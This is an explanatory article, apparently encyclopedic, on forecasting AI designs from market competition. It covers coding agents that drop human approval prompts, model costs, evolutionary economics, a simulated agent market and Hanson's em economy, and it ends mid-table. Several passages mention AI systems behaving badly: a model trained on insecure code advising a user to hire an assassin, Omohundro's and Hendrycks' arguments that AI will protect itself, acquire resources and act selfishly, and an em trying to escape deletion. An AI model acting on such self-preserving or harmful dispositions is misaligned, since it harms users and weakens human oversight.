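# Predicting AI systems from economic competition

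## What it means to predict AI from economics

To predict AI systems from economic competition, a forecaster asks which designs firms and consumers would keep buying when competing designs are available, and expects those designs to become common. The forecaster doesn't need to know how anyone will build the systems. Economists, futurists and AI safety researchers have used this method since the 1990s on questions such as how independently AI systems will act and whether one general system or many specialised ones will do most of the work.

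Suppose two systems write software equally well, but the first waits for a person to approve each action and the second works until the job is finished. The first takes up the time of an employee who could be doing something else, so the forecast is that most firms will buy the second, unless the approvals prevent mistakes that cost more than the employee's time.

For programming tools this has largely come true. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask permission before most edits and commands. In August 2026 Anthropic dropped that default on most of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users were already approving 97% of the requests. Business customers who had adopted the new mode also shipped about 25% more code changes, though this is weaker evidence because the teams that switched early may already have been busier.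 Amazon followed in November with its own coding tool, Kiro. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, looked at one week of command-line sessions and found that users had granted 97.1% of requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched approvals off from the start.

### The four steps

The forecast about approvals rests on four steps, and so does every other forecast of this kind:

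1. Name the job and the people who pay for it.
2. List the rival designs that could do it.
3. Compare what each design costs in full, and how good its results are.
4. Forecast that the design with the best balance of the two will spread.

Forecasters can easily miss a possible design. The question above offered two, but the market moved towards a third. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's new default, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Kiro's new option works in much the same way, but still turns to the user when the reviewing model has low confidence. A forecaster who had considered only "human approval" and "no approval" would have predicted the move away from human approval but missed the use of a reviewing model.

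The cost comparison has to include the time people spend approving the AI's actions, as well as the price of the AI. Giri and Raina report that Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or editing a file. Suppose that a long task takes 200 tool calls, that each request takes half a minute of a programmer's attention, and that the programmer costs $60 an hour. The task then brings about 32 interruptions, which take 16 minutes and cost $16. If the AI's own work costs $25, approval adds nearly two thirds to the bill. If it costs $2.50, approval makes up most of the bill, so cheaper AI makes the human check look more expensive by comparison. At Kiro's approval rate, the programmer would refuse about one of the 32 requests. The $16 could be well spent if the refused command would have deleted a customer database, but wasted if the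 programmer merely preferred a different file name.

A design is economically competitive if buyers or developers would not abandon it for a cheaper or better available rival. Selection pressure is the tendency of some designs to spread in a market and others to fall out of use because of their costs and results. Both ideas are used to infer designs from market conditions, while much economic writing about AI starts with a design and infers its economic effects. RAND, an American research institute, models the economic effects of two possible designs: AI that only assists people, and AI agents that can do human work and copy themselves. The method here is to predict which of these designs people would pay for.

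### Models and what they cost

Most of the AI systems discussed here run on large language models. *Artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, describes these as systems trained on massive amounts of data to understand and generate human-like language. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the one-off computation that produces the model, and inference is running the trained model to get answers. Developers measure and price the model's use in tokens, which are units of text about three quarters of an English word long.

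The same model can serve as a tool AI, which informs or advises while a human decides and acts, or drive an agent, which pursues a task over many steps without approval of each one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) repeats a well-known example of an instruction an agent might take: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

Training is a fixed cost because the developer pays it once, however much the model is used. Inference is a marginal cost, since every use adds to the bill. Once a developer has paid for training, it gains from any sale above the marginal cost, so it can cut prices when a rival appears.

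For a buyer, the marginal cost of a task is what the provider charges for it. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that its best public model reads and $40 per million that it writes. In the firm's tests this came to $26.54 per task, the highest of 73 models. The price per token is a poor guide by itself, because some models write far more than others for the same work. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens over all the tests, against a median of about 73 million. Cost per task can also fall by more than the price per token. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol equals the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's price per token is 20% of Astra's, so the rest of the saving has to come from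 using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. If a coding agent leaves a hole in a shop's website and thieves take the customers' card details, the customers bear part of the loss. "Full cost" in the third step means the full cost to whoever makes the choice, so the customers' loss counts only to the extent that a court, a regulator or angry customers can make the shop bear it. The third step leaves out the rest because the aim is to forecast what people will buy, which may differ a good deal from what they ought to buy.

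### Who sells the best models in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the most capable models. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, with a score of 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The order at the top depends on the tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance and biology.

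Artificial Analysis's Pareto frontier for cost per task lists the models that no rival beats on score without costing more. This list is more useful for a forecast from competition, because it comes close to measuring which models are "economically competitive". In November, most of the models on it were OpenAI's, and the rest were Anthropic's and Meta's. Google had none on the list, despite having a model that scored 60. Google still sells models, since buyers also care about speed, existing contracts and how well a model fits the software they already use, none of which the frontier measures.

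The leading companies keep their models' weights private and sell access. They are followed by developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases of such models and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Still, a firm that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for its training, only for running it and any fee the licence requires.

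*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly sold closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo (Amazon, 2026), released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

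A lead of a few months is short for an industry with fixed costs this large. A buyer who dislikes some feature of a leading model, such as its price or how often it asks permission, can usually find a substitute that does what the leader did a few months earlier. For many jobs that is enough. Mozilla thinks either will do on tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and Kan and colleagues write that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". But on the most demanding work, the leaders have few rivals and more freedom to build what they like.

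### Other ways to forecast

The most direct alternative is to study the architecture, the internal design of the network, and work out what it can and cannot do. This gives detailed answers about an existing system, but fewer about its behaviour than one might hope, because how and why neural networks work is still largely mysterious, according to Hadfield and Koh. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, after which it also advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin. Knowing the architecture would not have led anyone to expect that. Economics would not have predicted it either, but it does support a forecast that a company whose product gives customers such advice will fix the product or lose the customers. That forecast still holds if the next generation of models uses a different architecture.

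Another approach extends the trend in scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. This helps a lot in predicting how capable systems will be but little in predicting what kind of systems they will be, since an agent and a tool AI can use the same model and so get the same score. The tests also keep changing. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a well-known science test from its index because the best models had saturated it. When it introduced a new version of the index in October, with more tests that developers cannot see in advance, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* had to rescale scores to compare several years, counting the best result of each era as 100.

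Amazon's announcement of Ergo shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the choice of test. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, Ergo 74.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3. On coding tasks from inside Amazon's businesses, which the company kept out of Ergo's training, Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. Amazon had good reason to prefer the first result, which makes the second somewhat more credible. Buyers often test models informally on their own work, and a forecast from competition depends on what they find.

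One can also ask developers what they intend to build. In 2024, OpenAI set out five stages of AI development, the third being agents that work for days on a user's behalf and the fifth being systems that can run a whole organisation. This was a good guide to agents, as OpenAI released its first one in January 2025. Stated intentions are good evidence of what a developer will attempt, but weaker evidence of what it will still be selling two years later, after customers have responded. Giri and Raina write that they consider approval prompts valuable because the prompts let users stop an action they did not expect. But their customers complained about the prompts, one of them "really tired of approving every single request", and Amazon built a way to avoid them.

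### Origins and use in safety research

The economist Robin Hanson made an early forecast of this kind in 1994, about an economy of emulated brains (software copies of particular human brains), and expanded it into a book in 2016. In 2008, Steve Omohundro used the economic theory of rational choice to argue that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, and in 2019 Eric Drexler made the case for many specialised AI services over a single general agent. Dan Hendrycks applied the theory of natural selection to AI in 2023. After considering the pressures on those who develop and deploy AI, he wrote that "from such considerations we can infer what AI agents will probably look like", which is the premise of the whole approach. Academic economists came to the question late. In 2025, Hadfield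 and Koh still listed it as open, though they said economists had the tools to answer it.

Several of these writers were interested in the method because they worried about the safety of advanced AI, and safety researchers must prepare for systems that do not yet exist. A new law or a reliable way of testing a model can take years to work out, while the leading models change every few months, so a precaution that fits only today's architecture may be obsolete before it is ready. A precaution can also fail because people will not put up with it. In 2025, a safety plan that relied on a person approving every step would have looked sound in theory. A forecaster who had considered the cost of programmers' time could have warned that users would approve requests without reading them or turn them off, and that a competitor would eventually offer to handle the requests for them.

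## How competition selects designs whatever their inner workings

In the 1940s, economists disagreed about whether businesses really choose their prices and workforces to maximise profit. Many managers reported in surveys that they used rules of thumb, which suggested that they didn't. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian argued that the managers' reasoning mattered less than either side supposed, because firms that keep losing money close and profitable ones survive, whatever the reasons for their decisions. An economist who knows which practices are profitable can therefore predict which will become common without knowing how any manager thinks. The case for forecasting AI from competition applies the same argument to AI designs.

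### Survival without foresight

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though none of the travellers knew where the petrol was. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move there too, even though no traveller has changed route.

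The condition for survival is positive realised profit, meaning that a firm has taken in more than it spent. This is a much weaker condition than maximum profit. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody is trying hard. Alchian thought that firms could not even aim at maximum profit, because each decision has a range of possible results and these ranges overlap. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces this doubt to Alchian's work at RAND, where estimates of the labour needed to build military aircraft were off by 25% on average.

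Suppose wages rise, and every businessman says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour per machine, which no one could have predicted from the survey.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, claiming that firms behave "as if" they were maximising their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand, much as an expert billiard player shoots as if working out the angles mathematically. He argued that a firm whose habits took it far from profitable behaviour would need outside money to stay open. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) quotes Friedman's argument at length. Alchian was more careful, and warned against assuming that practices converge on what perfect foresight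 would have chosen. Alchian's version is usually enough for forecasting AI, since a forecaster needs to say which of the available designs will do better, even if none is the best possible.

Some firms survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Manne and Zywicki argue that a firm's existence is some evidence of its relative efficiency. By Borel's arithmetic, one firm's long survival is very weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if many firms with a certain practice outlast many firms without it.

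### Tight budgets and random choices

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that some of the predictions hold even if buyers choose at random. Peck (2006) gives the algebra. A shopper with income *I* who spends a fraction *α* of it on a good with price *p* buys *αI/p* units. If the fractions are random, average purchases are the average fraction times *I/p*, which falls as the price rises. Suppose each shopper has $20 to divide between onions and other food, and every division is equally likely. On average, shoppers spend half their money on onions, so they buy an average of ten each at $1 and five at $2, even though nobody considered the price.

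Becker's account of sellers is closer to Alchian's. According to *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), he argued that more producers can cover their costs when the price is high, and that those who can't must eventually stop producing. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) quotes Becker's conclusion that the main evidence for rational households is equally good evidence for irrational ones.

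According to Econlib, the argument applies only to constraints that directly change what people can choose. It predicts that customers will buy fewer tokens from a model whose price has doubled, but not which of two equally priced models they will prefer. Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in 1962 that somebody in the market has to be acting on purpose, because prices would never reach equilibrium if everyone simply accepted them.

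Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested a similar idea by replacing human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers. Each program was assigned a value or a cost for the good, and could not buy for more than that value or sell for less than that cost. The programs achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. This result can be reconciled with Sundstrom (2014), who cautions that Becker's argument doesn't show markets to be efficient, because efficiency requires rational individuals. Becker's shoppers have a budget but, unlike Gode and Sunder's programs, no preferences that a market could satisfy. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, reports that in later simulations some market outcomes are robust while others depend on how intelligent the traders are.

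In 1994, the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn gave a more general account of when a forecaster can ignore people's psychology. They write that rational-choice explanation is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained" (quoted in Protevi 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*). Peasants close to starvation avoid risk whatever their temperament, because one bad harvest could kill them. A political party that must win elections is easier to predict than a voter, who loses almost nothing by voting on a whim.

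AI companies differ in the same way. A small firm that resells a chatbot on thin margins has to use a cheap model, and a forecaster can predict this while knowing very little about its managers. The leading developers have few rivals on the most demanding work, so competition constrains them much less. Forecasts based on competition should therefore be more reliable for the crowded parts of the market than for the leading developers, whose models matter most.

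### Reading a design from its surroundings

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, applied this kind of thinking to artefacts. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) describes them as things moulded by a purpose to fit an environment. Someone who knows that a clock tells the time can predict what its hands will show at noon without knowing how its gears work. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of the same book, Simon discusses an ant crossing uneven ground. The ant's cells are extremely complex, but most of that detail may be irrelevant to the path it takes. In *Markets as Artifacts*, Sunder connects the idea to the zero-intelligence traders, whose market also worked without any theory of its parts.

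Simon recognised a limit to this reasoning. A perfectly skilful actor's performance shows only what the play demands and nothing about the actor. But real people and organisations adapt imperfectly, and their own limits show where they fail to meet the demands of their environment. The assassin advice from the model trained on insecure code is such a failure, since no customer had demanded it.

### Anticipating, dropping and copying

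Competition changes the AI designs on sale in three ways: developers anticipate what customers will want, customers drop products that serve them badly, and rivals copy whatever seems to be selling.

Developers can drop a bad design before it becomes a product if they expect customers to reject it, so the design can disappear without anyone going bankrupt. But this depends on developers being right about their customers, and they may all make the same mistake.

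Losing customers is the closest equivalent to running out of petrol in Alchian's example of the travellers. But customers can only respond to what they notice. A slow or expensive model annoys them at once, while a model that misreads one clause in every hundred contracts could keep its customers for years.

Alchian expected a lot of copying, because a manager who can't work out the best action can still see which firms are doing well. Managers copy what successful firms have in common, including habits that had nothing to do with the success. They also copy imperfectly, and an imperfect copy occasionally turns out better than the original, which Alchian counted as a source of innovation. In AI, rivals can easily copy a price or a default setting, but training methods are harder to copy because developers keep most of them secret.

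The decline of approval prompts in programming tools probably involved all three. An outsider can't easily tell whether Amazon was copying Anthropic or responding to its own customers' complaints. The forecast is the same either way, which is one reason it can succeed without inside information.

Costs also influence what developers try to invent. The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, firms look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Suppose that a programming job takes $10 of computing and $10 of a programmer's attention, and that a team of engineers could cut either by a fifth. Either project would save $2 per job. If the price of computing then falls by 80%, the computing project would save only 40 cents, so the engineers would do better to save attention. The reviewing models in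 Claude Code and Kiro, for example, use more computing to save the user's time.

W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to reduce their total costs and will welcome a saving on any input. That is true, but the same percentage saving is worth more on inputs that firms spend more on. The objection matters more where savings on the expensive input are much harder to find. Hicks has some historical support. Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan compared farming in the United States and Japan from 1880 to 1960. American farmers, who had plenty of land and few workers, got machines that saved labour, while Japanese farmers, who were short of land, got fertilisers and rice varieties that raised yields.

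### How fast a better design spreads

Evolutionary theorists describe the spread of a successful type with the replicator rule:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

In a market, a design's fitness is the factor by which its use grows in one period. If a new design has 1% of the market and a fitness of 1.05, while everything else has a fitness of 1, the new design has a 5% advantage. Average fitness is 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0005. After one period, the new design's share is 1% × 1.05 ÷ 1.0005, or about 1.05%, an increase too small to notice.

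A new design with 1% of the market and a 5% advantage takes about 94 periods to reach half the market. The ratio of its share to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% each period, so it reaches 1 to 1 after *t* periods, where 1.05^*t* = 99 and *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05. With a 50% advantage, it takes about 11 periods.

If a period is a month, 94 periods are nearly eight years. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so a 5% advantage specific to one model will disappear long before it spreads. It could still matter if it comes from a feature that developers keep from one model to the next, such as working without approvals. A design with a 50% advantage takes over in less than a year. Forecasts from competition are therefore safest when the difference in cost or quality is large, or when the feature carries over to new models.

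The rule describes customers who switch gradually while a design's advantage stays constant. A developer can move users to a new design much faster by changing the default for many of them at once, as Anthropic did in Claude Code on most of its plans.

### A market of twenty agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested whether selection alone could change the behaviour of AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026). Each run began with 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In every round each agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

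Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer but nothing for tokens. In the other, they paid one unit for each token they wrote but nothing for mistakes. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The same model did the rewriting and was told only to vary the text. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rule, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they had no way to plan.

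Rewriting might have changed the prompts in a consistent direction even without a market. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end (of 20) |
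|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The payments explain most of this. Under the fine, an agent that is right 37% of the time loses about 215 units a round, and it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. Under the token charge, the average agent at first spent 309 units a round to earn 100, so it went bankrupt in about five rounds. In the last round, the average agent was still losing 60 units. The population survived these losses because new agents kept arriving with 1,000 units each, much as investors' money can keep loss-making companies open.

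Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to suggest that the rewriting model tends to add helpful detail. Comparison with the neutral runs shows that selection accounts for the higher accuracy under the fine and for both falls under the token charge. It doesn't show that selection accounts for the extra tokens under the fine, since 443 was not significantly more than the neutral condition's 383.

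Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market put no price on it. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, so selecting for one also changes the other. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and nearly as high in the neutral condition, so it must come from the model rather than the market. Sonnet 4.6, with its separate thinking mode switched off, multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out the steps. Prompts that suppressed the steps saved money but made the answers much less accurate. By the final rounds, surviving prompts in the token market included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market asked agents to double-check their calculations.

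A forecaster who knew only the payment rule could have predicted the fall in token use. To predict the fall in accuracy, the forecaster would also have needed to know how this model does arithmetic, because short answers can be accurate, as a pocket calculator's are. Forecasters can therefore use market conditions to predict which trait will spread, but they need help from people who study models to predict what other changes will come with it, since those depend on how the system works inside.

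Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues expect agents that do bad work to fare worse where buyers check it, but they did not test a market that priced both accuracy and tokens. Their result applies best to work that buyers can't or don't check. They also compare the cheap, useless answers to the selfish behaviour that Dan Hendrycks predicts for AI under competition, though no agent in the experiment pursued anything for itself.

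### The best design that someone has tried

The standard objection to all such arguments is that selection finds the best variant present, which may be far from the best possible. Under the replicator rule, a design with a share of zero stays at zero however good it would be. In the token market, the ideal agent would have used a calculator to get the right answer cheaply, but it could never appear because the researchers gave the agents no calculator and varied only their prompts. Alchian accepted the point and wrote that success is selected from "the various actions actually tried". A forecaster therefore has to judge both how likely someone is to build a design and how well it would sell.

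Improvement by small steps can also stop short of the best design. Alchian compares it to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach a higher one. A company that has to lose money before it reaches a better design may not survive long enough to get there, and an established leader with weak competition has little reason to try.

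Sidney Winter raised a different difficulty in 1964. Selection can only accumulate if successful firms keep doing what made them successful, and Levallois notes that several critics, including Winter, found nothing in Alchian's theory to ensure that they would. A firm that did well by chance this year may grow and then act quite differently next year. Winter added that habits that happen to suit today's prices may be wrong for tomorrow's. The first problem is less serious for AI than for firms, because a model's weights and system prompt are files that a developer can copy exactly for millions of customers. The second applies fully, because the prices of computing and tokens change quickly.

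Selection doesn't always favor even the best variant present. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that rational investors can lose out to less rational ones, because survival depends on how wealth grows over many periods and not on the average return from each choice. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time. An investor who stakes everything gains 20% per round on average, more than with any smaller stake, but has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. An investor who stakes a fifth of their money each time gains only 4% per round on average but never goes broke. An AI company that spends all its money on one training run is like the first investor, even if that run offered the highest average return.

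Chance disrupts selection most when there are few competitors. In the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of the founding agents had no descendants left after 25 rounds, even though no agent had an advantage. Only three companies sell the most capable models, so one bad year could eliminate both a company and its good design. It is safer to forecast which features will spread than which company will win, because several companies can adopt the same feature.

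## The economy of emulated brains as a worked forecast

Robin Hanson's account of a world run by emulated brains, or ems, is the most detailed forecast based on economic competition. To make an em, engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and join the models into software that can do that person's work. Hanson first worked out the economics in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he extended the analysis to cities, law, war, religion and love, mostly by asking which workers and habits would survive once employers could copy a worker.

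### Three assumptions

Hanson assumes that ems will arrive before any other kind of AI can do most human jobs, because he thinks copying intelligence should be easier than understanding it. A programmer can move an old program to a new computer without knowing how the program works, and Hanson expects engineers to do the same with brains.

Hanson also assumes that ems stay opaque. Engineers can run them faster or slower and make a limited set of tweaks, but can't usefully rearrange them. An em therefore keeps the abilities, habits and desires of the original person, so Hanson can apply research on human workers to it.

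Finally, he assumes strong competition and light regulation, partly because such scenarios are easier to analyse, as he told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, and partly because he expects places that welcome ems to outgrow places that restrict them. If most governments were cautious, the em economy would grow in the few places where they weren't, and those places would soon dominate the world.

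### From cheap copying to low wages

Hanson's example from 1994 is an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. If lawyers' wages are high enough, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and pay it back. The same is true of later copies. Each one adds a lawyer to the market, so wages fall until they reach the lowest income at which she would still agree to another.

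Most ems could refuse to copy themselves without changing the result much. A few willing ems can supply the whole market by copying themselves, as long as there are enough of them that they can't agree to keep wages up. A human population can't respond to high wages this way, because a new lawyer takes decades to raise and educate.

Hanson gave io9 a formula for the wage in each type of job:

wage = cost of running the em + (cost of teaching the job ÷ number of copies) + the extra pay needed to attract a second competitor

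Suppose that running an em lawyer costs $5,000 a year, that teaching one the job costs $500,000, and that each copy works for a year. If there are ten copies, each costs $55,000. If there are 100,000, the teaching adds only $5 to each copy, for a total of $5,005. Wages this low also depend on competition, because a group of copies without a rival could limit its numbers and charge far more. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks.

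Copying also changes who gets the work. Today the best contract lawyer in a country can take only so many cases, so the hundredth-best still makes a good living. If employers could hire another copy of the best lawyer at the same price, few would want the hundredth-best. Hanson concludes that most wages would go to about 1,000 "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. The typical em would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and unusually willing to work for low pay, because selection favours low cost as well as high quality. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that copies of one person might do worse in creative trades, where employers want people who think differently from each other.

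An em that works for eight hours and rests for 16 needs 24 hours of computing. A copy that starts fresh, works for eight hours and then ends needs only eight for the same work. Hanson expects these short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work, although whatever they learn is lost.

Biological humans could not live on such wages. Those with shares or land could still grow rich, because total wealth would rise, but the rest would depend on charity or the state. A government could try to prevent this with a minimum wage or a limit on copying. Hanson argues that employers would hide their copies, and that countries with strict rules would fall behind.

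How quickly they would fall behind depends on growth. Hanson expects an em economy to double every month or so, partly because today's manufacturing equipment could copy itself in a few weeks or months. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim", since zoning rules or a shortage of some natural resource could slow growth. If Caplan is right, cautious governments would have years rather than months to respond, and it would be much less safe to assume light regulation.

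### Groups that sacrifice their members

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

In Shulman's simplest example, an employer saves an em's state when it is rested and at its sharpest. For each short task, the employer starts a copy from that state and deletes it when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times on tasks under an hour. An em that cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion, while a member of a superorganism would accept it. The superorganism could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best performers.

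Once wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group with even a modest productivity advantage can bid up the price of computing until its rivals can no longer afford to run. Shulman expects the same pressure between countries. In his example, a country can destroy its enemy but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies. He therefore expects superorganisms to predominate unless some form of global government can control the competition.

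Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that sharing values is expensive and that cheaper arrangements bring most of the same gains. For example, an em can agree before copying itself that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, so applying those rights within a clan would cost little extra. Hanson also points out that organisms and firms hold together much better than species and nations, which suggests that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow.

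The two accounts overlap, because Hanson's spurs also work briefly and then end. They disagree about whether this requires devotion to the group or only a contract. Hanson's evidence from firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because no firm can restore its employees each morning to an earlier, loyal state. His better argument is that restoring copies also erases what they have learned. Copies that adapt to different jobs get better at them but become less alike, and it may be impossible to merge them again. A superorganism would have to give up some of that skill to keep its members alike, so Hanson expects em organisations to be somewhat larger than human ones but far smaller than a civilisation.

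### What efficient minds might lose

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that competition might remove what makes minds valuable. Humour, play, art and love take time and energy, and though they may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, they might not help an upload earn money. Bostrom also imagined uploads replacing their mental functions one by one with specialised modules that worked better, until no conscious person remained, though the economy could keep growing. He thought that only global coordination could reliably prevent this, and Shulman gives the same danger as a reason for ems to form a world government.

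The essayist and psychiatrist Scott Alexander similarly predicted that ems in Hanson's scenario would be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that many human traits are useful at work. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people form and keep relationships. Because these traits are correlated with productivity, selection for productivity would keep them.

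This defence depends on ems being opaque. Employers have to accept daydreaming along with concentration only as long as engineers can't separate the two. After that, each trait has to be profitable to last. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era, so it doesn't answer Bostrom's worry about the longer term.

### Caplan's robot-like ems

Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, agreed with him in an earlier Econlib post that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence. But he expects a very different kind of worker than Hanson does, and asks why employers who can copy anyone wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, also on Bet On It, he calls it "silly" to discuss the love lives and religion of such ems.

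Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not especially submissive. In a later post there, *The Future of Slavery*, he reported evidence that docile people tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but also more neurotic, which hurts.

Caplan also expects owners to motivate ems with threats. Hanson objects that pain seems to work only for routine, physical labour. Caplan answers in Econlib (2016) that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked quickly and well in fear of their lives. He adds that threats usually fail because a slave owner doesn't know what each slave can do, sets the quota too high and punishes people who couldn't have met it. An em's owner could run a few dozen copies, see what they achieve, and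 hold the others to that standard.

Caplan is right that studies of free workers can't show how captive ones would perform, but a single weapons programme is weak evidence for his own view. Hanson also argues that low wages leave little for a slave owner to take. If an em earns $1.05 for every dollar it costs to run, enslaving it gains the owner at most five cents, and the owner has to pay for supervision out of that. This argument holds only if free and enslaved ems produce the same amount, which Caplan denies.

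### The five-page test

Caplan said that if he was right about docility and slavery, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson thought that most of the book didn't depend on docility and challenged him to check five random pages. A random number generator picked pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. Caplan went through them in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". On page 304, for example, Hanson suggests that ems, who never fall physically ill, might claim temporary mental illness to get out of social obligations. Caplan answers that robot-like ems won't want excuses for anything.

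Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. Of the 23 passages that Caplan had quoted, he set aside four as misreadings or as passages that Caplan hadn't really judged. Caplan had accepted seven of the remaining 19 and rejected 12, which makes Hanson 63% wrong by Caplan's own marks. Hanson sorted the 12 by cause:

| What Caplan's objection rests on | Passages rejected |
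|---|---|
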